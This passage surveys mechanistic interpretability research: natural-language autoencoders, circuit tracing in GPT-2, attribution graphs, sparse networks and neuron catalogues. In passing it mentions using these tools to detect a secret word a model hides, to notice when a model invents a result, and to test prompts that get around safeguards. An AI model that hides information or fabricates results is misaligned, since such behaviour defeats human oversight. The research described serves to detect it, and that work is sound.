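Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the texts often contain false statements about what the model has read. For example, a text about Korean history might name a source that never appeared. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur across neighboring tokens are more often true. On average, deleting true claims hurts the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a single claim is true.

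The researchers also looked for a private code between the two networks. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a further check, scoring the text with a reconstructor that wasn't trained alongside the verbalizer.

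Interventions are better evidence that the texts can describe something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the verbalizer's text at the end of the previous line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the text to be about a mouse, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house". This result supports only one theme in one text, and the rest of that text included lines of verse that weren't in the prompt.

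Further training improves the reconstruction without always improving the explanation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained several versions on Qwen3-8B. They found that the model could usually judge a book's period or a writer's native language better from the verbalizer's texts than from the original passage, so the texts reveal information that the model has but doesn't readily report. All test scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the reconstruction kept improving, but the texts became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods the model used for mathematical problems. They suggest that such information contributes little to the reconstruction and that more useful clues, such as quotations from the input, may displace it.

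The verbalizer could also read 28 layers and a weighted average of earlier activations, which helped on several tests. The reconstructor still had to match only one layer, because adding more target layers brought no benefit. Rewarding true claims in a short final round of training made the texts more accurate, but using that reward throughout training made them vague.

Each explanation describes one activation in about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation at a single layer would take 5 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Averaging over longer stretches made it easier, up to a point, to notice that the model had invented a result, because signs of the invention were present throughout the passage. But it made it harder to find a secret word the model was hiding, because the word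 appeared mainly in the activations at the start of the model's reply.

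## Tracing the circuit behind one behaviour

A list of learned features or weight pieces shows the parts of a network, but not how they combine to produce an output. Circuit analysis works this out for one behaviour at a time, such as closing a string in code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The result is a circuit, a small set of connected parts that produce the behaviour together, which leaves the rest of the network unexplained.

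### From a behavior to a set of parts

The analyst first chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts that call for it, and a measure of how well the network performs. The analyst then ablates the network's internal parts one at a time, or replaces each part's activity with its activity on a different prompt, and records how the measure changes. The parts that affect the measure form the candidate circuit. Finally, the analyst checks whether these parts can produce the behaviour without the others.

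The choice of prompts limits what this procedure can find. Suppose a network implements the lending model with one part that works out an answer from income and another that reverses the answer for flagged applicants. If no test applicant is flagged, ablating the second part changes nothing. The circuit then contains only the first part and reproduces 100% of the test decisions, but only 90% of the decisions on all applicants. For this reason, Zhao's book on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), treats every mechanistic explanation as relative to a behavior and a distribution of examples.

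### How GPT-2 picks the right name

The classic example is how a model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that has occurred only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from 15 templates and found that GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They measured performance by subtracting the wrong name's score from the right name's, using the model's scores before they are converted into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name.

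Wang and colleagues examined the attention heads in GPT-2 Small. The model has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each weights the earlier tokens in its own way. To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average output over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names. This average keeps information about the grammar, which all these sentences share, but loses information about which name occurs twice. Setting the output to zero gave noisier results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the head's usual level of activity.

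A head can affect the output directly or by influencing other heads. To separate the two, the researchers swapped in a head's output from a three-name sentence, but only along the direct route to a chosen destination. They started with the final scores as the destination and worked backward:

1. Three heads in the later layers copy the right name to the output. When given a name to copy, these "name movers" ranked it among their top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.
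2. Four earlier heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, mostly by passing on its position.
3. Several heads in still earlier layers detect the repetition. Some match the second "John" to the first directly. Others do it in two steps, using information about "John" that an earlier head has written onto the token after it.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, including two heads that make the right name less likely. The researchers speculate that these two limit the model's loss from confident mistakes.

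### Three tests

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit in three ways. Write $F(C)$ for the average score difference when they ablate every head outside the circuit $C$, and $F(M)$ for that of the whole model. The first test, published under the name faithfulness, requires

$$|F(M)-F(C)|$$

to be small. Because it compares only outputs, it doesn't show whether the circuit computes them in the same way as the model. It measures recovery, the share of the model's performance that remains when only the explained parts are kept. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance, and the odds in favor of the right name drop to about 22 to 1. The 26 heads don't achieve this alone, though, because the researchers left all the MLPs running. Without any of the MLPs after the first, GPT-2 can't do the task, and the circuit doesn't explain what they contribute.

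The second test, completeness, checks whether the circuit and the model still match after the same damage to both. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit,

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tried only a sample. Random subsets gave small gaps, and so did removing whole groups of heads. But when they built up $K$ one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The worst sets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody has a clear account of why they matter.

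The third test, minimality, looks for heads that don't belong. For each head $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other heads for which

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the model's original score, so none is idle, but some contribute very little.

The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If GPT-2 rules out names that occur twice, repeating the right name should make it answer wrongly more often. Adding "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, whereas with an extra sentence about John the share was 0.4%. This supports the idea that GPT-2 rules out repeated names. However, the circuit did not fully describe how the network processed the altered text, because some heads responded to the second "Mary" in a way that the researchers could not have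 seen with the original sentences.

### How backup heads hide a gap

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the score fell by only 5%. Other heads, which don't normally copy the right name to the output, did so instead. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random units and so favours networks that still work without them.

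Suppose that part A does a job and part B does it only when A is off. A circuit that contains only A has perfect recovery, since ablating B changes nothing while A is working. If $K$ is A, however, ablating it makes the circuit fail completely, while the model still does the job with B. Backups can also hide the main mechanism, because an analyst who ablates A in the intact network sees hardly any effect and may conclude that A is unimportant.

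In GPT-2, a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the two opposing heads came within 0.1 of the model's score, a gap of about 3%. Judged only by how closely it recovers that score, it does better than the full circuit. However, it failed the completeness test much more easily than the full circuit, because even random subsets and whole groups produced large gaps. The step-by-step search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

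The first test can be applied to any explanation in terms of internal parts. It involves replacing everything outside the explanation with baseline values and seeing whether the behavior survives. Zhao defines a circuit in these terms, as a small set of variables that is sufficient to reproduce a behavior under specified interventions. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a version in which the baseline values come from a run on an altered prompt, and report that circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behavior. The part A circuit would score perfectly on any such test, so passing shows that the parts are enough to produce the behavior but doesn't rule out other ways the network could produce it.

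### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, but Barez and colleagues describe several algorithms that automate the search. One of them, ACDC, starts at the model's output and works backward through the connections between its parts. It replaces the value each connection carries with the value from an altered prompt, and deletes the connection if performance changes by less than a set threshold. If either of two connections can do the same job, ACDC deletes the one it tests first and keeps the other, so the resulting circuit depends on the order of testing.

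Testing every connection this way takes a separate run of the network for each. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effects from slopes:

$$s_{ij}\approx\frac{\partial P}{\partial h_{ij}}\cdot\big(h_{ij}^{\text{clean}}-h_{ij}^{\text{altered}}\big),$$

where $P$ is the performance measure and $h_{ij}$ is what part $i$ sends to part $j$. Two forward runs and one backward pass give the estimates for all connections. But a slope is reliable only for small changes. If performance rises with $h$ up to 1 and then levels off, the slope at $h=2$ is zero, and the estimate is zero too, even though replacing 2 with 0 would remove the whole effect.

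Other algorithms use gradient descent to learn which connections the network can do without. They usually find smaller circuits, but the results vary with the random starting point and the training settings. Most early methods also treated a connection as equally important at every position in the text. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies this assumption as a gap. In the name circuit, for example, most heads act at one particular word.

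Automation makes it practical to trace many more circuits, but someone still has to supply the prompts and the performance measure. The algorithms return a list of heads and connections, and working out what each one does is a separate task.

### Attribution graphs for single prompts

Whole heads and MLPs often do several unrelated things, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built circuits from learned features instead. They first replaced all of a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and left the attention steps unchanged. On an 18-layer language model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens.

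To explain a particular output, the researchers correct the replacement model for one prompt. They add the transcoder's error back at each step and hold the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. The corrections guarantee that the replacement model's output matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

The attribution graph shows how the corrected model reaches its output. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible outputs and the corrections, which appear as error nodes. With attention held fixed, the total input to a feature $t$ is a plain sum over earlier nodes,

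$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of node $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$ on this prompt. Each term is one edge of the graph. Error nodes have edges leading out but none leading in, so the trail ends wherever it meets one.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the share of the behavior explained by about 20%. On one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes accounted for 87% of the input to the nodes that mattered most. A graph with 55 nodes accounted for 70%, and one with 27 nodes accounted for 58%.

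The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku is one of the clearest. One path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. Only the last digit changed, as the graph implies, although the graph doesn't explain every such result. In a companion paper on the same model, the team judged that graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

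The most serious omission is attention. The graphs show what information attention moves between tokens, but not why it moves it. When asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature that marks B as the correct option, but omits the key step of how the model matched 1945 to the question. Too many error nodes can also hide a circuit. For a disguised request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace how the model came to refuse.

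Later work has partly filled the first gap. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns by pairs of interacting features and adds the results to the graphs. The explanations are often still complicated because a single attention behavior tends to be spread over many heads. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe how researchers at five organizations have replicated and extended the graphs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) traces circuits through ordinary neurons, without a transcoder.

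Other research has made the graphs look less trustworthy. A cross-layer feature can write to every later layer, so it can replace a chain of steps with a single step. In an example from *Circuit Tracing*, which uses a prompt about capital cities, transcoders trained one layer at a time show a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version collapses the chain into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but hides the repeated steps if the original model takes them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested this on a small logical model whose real circuit was known. The transcoder rewrote multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits, which reproduced the model's behavior through the wrong mechanism.

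Experiments on the 18-layer model point to a similar problem. Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature in both the original and the corrected replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions, but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. A graph is therefore better evidence about neighboring steps than about a long chain of them.

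Even an accurate graph covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They also tried to read the transcoder's connections without any prompt, which would give a map for all inputs, but many of the strongest connections link features that are never active together and so have no effect. The map became readable when they kept only the features active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but then it covered only addition.

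### Training networks to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues changed the network instead of the explanation method. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

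The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. They held every part of the network outside the circuit at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the rest of the network doesn't seem to contain a strong backup for these tasks.

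The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark the model predicts next.

In another circuit, the network measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that this would fail on long lists, because extra tokens dilute the average. Both the circuit and the complete network did fail on them, as did ordinary networks of similar ability. Predicting a new failure is much stronger evidence for a circuit than reproducing the behavior used to find it.

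Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated the smaller circuits on most of three language tasks and then tested whether they describe the network. In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that would perform a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, while a circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10. The search can apparently assemble a circuit for a task the network never learned, by ablating the right combination of other parts.

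A second test used a wider family of prompts. In "when {first name} was at the store, {second name} urged", the next word should be "him" or "her" to match the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. The full network was right on 89% of these prompts and on 81% of prompts where the genders matched, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 searches that reached the target loss found circuits that were almost always wrong when the genders matched.

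Drori set ablated parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to averages. Drori suspects that averages would give more faithful circuits, but with averages even the circuit for choosing a pronoun needed about 100 nodes. The results are evidence against the search procedure, but they leave open whether sparse training itself makes networks easier to understand. A researcher who works on weight decomposition commented on the post, reporting similar problems with ablated parts that cancel out and recommending the remedy used in that work, ablating random or deliberately harmful subsets.

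Sparse networks also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary networks of similar ability. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse networks will ever match the most capable models, so they tried using them to explain an existing model. They trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two before every attention step and every MLP. They trained the sparse network so that a mixture of layers from both would still give the ordinary network's outputs.

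They then changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across the bridge to the ordinary network, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for lines of code that end in a colon had a weaker effect. These tests of two signals in a four-layer network show that some of what the sparse network represents carries over to the ordinary one, but not that the ordinary network computes it through the same circuit.

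### Why circuits do not add up to a model

Explaining a whole model by tracing a circuit for every behavior and putting them together requires a complete list of behaviors. This would work for the lending model, where every applicant is either flagged or unflagged, but a language model has no such list. Researchers chose the category "completing a sentence with the right name", and they could divide the same text into behaviors in endless other ways. A circuit also does not always carry over to similar models. In GPT-2 Medium, some of the heads with the largest direct effect on the names' scores don't draw on either name, which suggests a more complicated mechanism.

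An alternative is to explain a model's parts one by one instead of its behaviors. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) uses a language model to describe when each weight matters and checks the description on new text from the full training distribution. The paper found acceptable descriptions for 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in sparse networks and 5% to 9% in ordinary ones. These percentages don't measure how much of the networks' behavior the described weights produce.

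Circuits also share parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that attention heads, like neurons, often have several unrelated roles. The name circuit uses heads already known for continuing repeated sequences, but here they signal the position of a repeated name. Even in a sparse network, the four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9. Tracing a circuit therefore shows an analyst only one use of each component. When a prompt calls for several behaviors, their circuits may also affect each other through these shared parts. Tests that hold everything outside one circuit at its average can't detect this.

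Counting the parts that appear in at least one circuit exaggerates how much an analyst understands. The name circuit includes 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, or 18%. If 20 behaviors each used 26 randomly chosen heads, about 98% of heads would belong to at least one circuit. Real circuits aren't random, but a few dozen narrow behaviors could easily involve nearly every head while leaving most of what the heads do unexplained.

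## Describing every neuron

Unlike a language model's behaviors, its neurons can all be listed. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 458,752 neurons in its MLPs, with 14,336 in each of 32 layers. An analyst who described them all accurately would have an account of every component of this kind. Researchers mostly abandoned this idea in favor of learned features because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In late 2026, several groups argued that they had given up too early.

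### The first catalogues

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages that activated it strongly and wrote a short description. GPT-4 then used only this description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of other passages, on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score was the correlation between these predictions and the neuron's real activity.

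In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that only about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the descriptions more strictly, checking whether a neuron was active on all the texts that referred to the described concept and on no others, and whether changing the neuron's activity changed how the model handled that concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept.

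A description that is too broad can also have a misleadingly high correlation with a neuron's activity. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains 20 such cases and 10 other uses of "stop". The description "the word 'stop'" predicts 30 activations, a third of them wrongly, but the correlation is still 0.81. If the test passages are mostly ones that activate the neuron strongly, they will contain few of the similar cases where it is inactive, which would reveal the error.

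Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce improved the method in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024) and applied it to every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model wrote 25 candidate descriptions of each neuron from the passages that activated the neuron most, and a second model, trained to predict activity from descriptions, picked the best. Having several candidates made a big difference. For one neuron, five descriptions scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The best was a list of word fragments containing "ab", such as "stab" and "LAB", and the worst was a vague phrase about technical information.

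On a set of neurons that people also described, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for the human ones. A correlation of 0.61 corresponds to about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activity. Four in five of the test passages activated the neuron strongly, so this figure doesn't measure how well the descriptions would do on ordinary text. The method cost about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model.

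Each neuron in Llama needs two descriptions because its activity can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the incoming vector $z$:

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(u\cdot z)\,(v\cdot z).$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into values near zero, so the first factor works as a gate. If $u\cdot z$ is 3, the first factor is 2.86, and a second factor of 2 or −2 makes the activity 5.7 or −5.7. If $u\cdot z$ is −3, the same second factors give activities of only about −0.3 and 0.3. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by its activity $a$ and adds the result to the token's vector, so reversing the sign of $a$ reverses the neuron's effect. The positive and negative sides are the neuron's two poles. In one neuron, the positive pole responds to mentions of the east coast and the negative pole to places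 in the Pacific Northwest. Llama-3.1-8B has 917,504 poles, and describing each in 15 words would take nearly 14 million words.

The catalogue describes only the strongest activity at each pole. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the model's behavior sometimes depends on weaker activity, which the descriptions might not fit. *NeuronScope* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for forcing a single description on each neuron, which makes the description vague when the neuron does several things.

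### The claim that neurons are already clean

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, became much more optimistic after months of studying neurons in newer models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related functions, and about 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

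The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the share of interpretable neurons rose from one to the other. The 1.7% came from GPT-4's attempts to predict activity in a 2019 model, and the 90% came from judgments about how many functions a pole has. A pole may have a recognizable main function even if its description would score badly as a prediction.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to a pattern called recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect something related to what it already detects, and then something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains why one neuron detects all three, but a description that mentioned only the letters would miss the last one.

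The percentages depend on how much weak activity an analyst includes. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activity extends to other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period. An analyst could call that one job or several. The definition of "weak" also matters. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on one token in 10,000. The top 3% of tokens, ranked by its activity, would then include 299 weak cases for every strong one. A cutoff at half the neuron's maximum activity would leave only the strong cases and make the neuron look much tidier. For strong activity, Cammarata estimates from small samples that closer to 97% of poles aren't arbitrary mixtures, and warns against relying on any single score.

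The essay drew both enthusiasm and doubt. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, including Cammarata's new explanation that a famous neuron responds to both cats and cars because it detects a V shape they share. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because a person can recognize the main function of most neurons and still understand very little of what they do together. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

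### Testing the descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, gives more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of such a model, a router sends every token to a few small MLPs, called experts, chosen from a much larger set. The experts chosen for one token have a total of 4,096 neurons per layer. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most active and set the rest to zero, removing 92.2% of the activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

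This is good evidence that strong activity matters most, since the researchers removed all the weak activations together. But a small rise in loss can correspond to a large share of training compute. In the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a 2.9% rise would take the loss from 2.71 to 2.79. By their figures, the model first reached a loss of 2.79 between 27% and 82% of the way through its training compute. The share could be quite different for a much larger model.

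To find out how many functions a neuron has, the researchers traced which earlier neurons caused a given activation and which later ones responded to it, then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Two texts can therefore belong to the same mode even if a person would see nothing in common between them. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. For example, one neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare second mode for tornadoes.

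AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in several ways. Given only a description, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy comparison. Few random passages mention any American state, so "American states" might do almost as well as "Colorado" for a Colorado neuron. Even with 95% accuracy, most predicted firings could be false if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires in one passage in 100 and the 5% error rate applies equally to passages with and without firing. Among 10,000 passages, the model would correctly predict 95 firings and wrongly predict 495.

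Another test measured how much of a neuron's effect the description preserves. The researchers ablated the neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then filled in activity that a language model had simulated from the description. In the range of strong activity, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. For example, if 80% of the damage could be undone, the simulation undid 58% of the total. That is impressive for a short English description, but the figure is for one neuron at a time. If every neuron ran on simulated values, the errors in each layer would feed into the next.

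The agents also used the descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description based on a coincidence in the collection would be unlikely to produce such text. But the test doesn't show whether a description is complete, because a text full of "diy" would activate Cammarata's neuron even if the description left out "do it yourself".

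### What a neuron contributes

Most automatic descriptions of neurons cover only what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work from Anthropic's fellowship program, instead starts from what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely in two prompts that have little in common, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's description in the Transluce catalogue, written from the texts that activate it, doesn't mention "John".

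Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This test is easier to pass than Cammarata's standard of one main job, because a neuron that contributes different concepts on different occasions can still pass. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, so a reader doesn't have to learn a new vocabulary for each layer.

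Other work uses neurons as the parts of circuits. Arora and colleagues tested this on the choice between singular and plural verbs, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Their circuits for Llama 3.1 8B contain individual neurons at particular words, so the same neuron at two words counts twice. They altered sentences by changing the subject from plural to singular or the reverse. They ranked the neurons by their effects, estimated from slopes much as in edge attribution patching, but with the attention patterns and gates held fixed. The highest-ranked neurons formed the circuit.

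Let $m$ be the average difference between the scores of the right and wrong verbs. The researchers measured it in the full model $M$, with only the circuit $C$ working normally, with only the neurons outside the circuit ($\overline C$) working normally, and with all the neurons at their average activity ($\varnothing$). They then calculated

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{m(\overline C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

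The left-hand ratio is the circuit's recovery and should be close to 1. The right-hand ratio is the share of the performance that the other neurons can produce without the circuit. It should be close to 0, and a high value would indicate backups like those in GPT-2's name circuit. About 200 neurons were enough to make both ratios nearly perfect on held-out sentences.

These circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had used the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are mixed together. Using the neurons' own activity instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. It also avoids the error terms that come with learned features, because the neurons are part of the original model.

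The researchers also found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps, such as working out which state a city is in before naming the state's capital. Changing these neurons' activity changed the model's answer. But the verb circuits explain only one choice in simple template sentences, and the attention heads kept working, so most of the model's computation lies outside these circuits.

### How many neurons one token needs

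Even if every neuron has a clear description, an explanation of one prediction may have to include too many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons have to stay active per token to keep the loss within 2.9% of its original value in each of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The table gives the results for the four families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token.

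| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but the number they need still rises. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grows 36-fold. Reading descriptions of the 286,000 neurons that the largest model needs for a single token would take more than three days at one description per second.

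Some of the increase may come from how the study sets its limit, which is 2.9% of the model's loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so their limit is stricter and requires more neurons. For example, the limit falls from 0.087 to 0.058 when the loss falls from 3 to 2. This seems unlikely to account for a 20-fold rise.

The count also covers everything used to assign probabilities to all possible next tokens. Someone who only wants to know why the model predicted "have" rather than "has" can ignore most of that, which is partly why Arora and colleagues needed so few neurons. A short account in terms of neurons may well be possible for a narrow question about one output, but a full account of how the model processes even one token looks much less manageable.

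inneratom-ai also recalculated the figure for the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. Besides the experts that the router chooses, each layer has a shared expert that processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left it untouched, so all of its neurons stayed active, but the 7.8% doesn't include them. With the shared expert counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. If all the neurons compete for a place on equal terms, 12% are enough to stay within the same limit. That is still a minority, but it is half as large again as the original figure.

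The router may also make neurons look more specialized than they are. If it sent an expert only numbers, every neuron in that expert would seem to specialize in numbers. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. The effect might be weaker in Goodfire's model, which inneratom-ai hasn't tested, because the choice of expert there depends less on the token.

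The study counted neurons without trying to describe them, so its results don't directly contradict the claim that 90% of poles have one main job. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test that claim.

### Dependence on the test text

Results about neurons also depend on the text that researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that people want to understand models largely to anticipate unexpected behavior, and explanations that work on familiar text may fail when a model behaves unexpectedly. The post asks what text Goodfire used and suggests harder kinds, including nonsense, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, system prompts, and sequences with an invented pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt.

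Average loss is particularly bad at revealing rare failures. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2, so a 2.9% rise is 0.058. If ablating the weak activations destroyed a behavior that affects one token in 1,000, and raised the loss on those tokens by 10, the average would rise by only 0.01. Losing a behavior that never occurs in the test text wouldn't change the average at all.

The text that Goodfire's agents wrote partly answers this, since it produced stronger activity than the researchers had seen in their collection. But the agents wrote it to fit the descriptions. A search for text that strongly activates a neuron but doesn't fit its description would be more likely to show what the description misses. inneratom-ai invited Goodfire's researchers to point out mistakes, and testingthewaters asked for details of the data, but neither post has any comments yet.

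### From the parts to the whole

Suppose the descriptions were perfect. They would still leave out how the neurons combine. A network with only two neurons can carry out the lending model. Let $h$ be 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, and let $f$ be 1 for an applicant with a flag and 0 for one without:

$$n_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(h+f),\qquad n_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(h+f-1),\qquad \text{output}=n_1-2n_2.$$

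The neuron $n_1$ is active for anyone with a high income or a flag, and twice as active for someone with both. The neuron $n_2$ is active only for someone with both. As in the lending model, the output is 1, meaning approval, for unflagged high earners and flagged low earners, and 0 for everyone else. Replacing the 2 with a 1 makes the network approve flagged high earners too. Both neurons are active for the same applicants as before, so even perfect descriptions of when they are active can't distinguish the two networks.

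An analyst who also knows what each neuron contributes can work out this network's output by adding two terms. In a large model, the contributions pass through many more layers, where they don't simply add up. A gated neuron multiplies two sums. If 1,000 earlier neurons contribute to both sums and the gate is open, the multiplication produces about a million products, each involving a pair of contributions. Most will be tiny, but a list describing each neuron separately doesn't identify the ones that matter.

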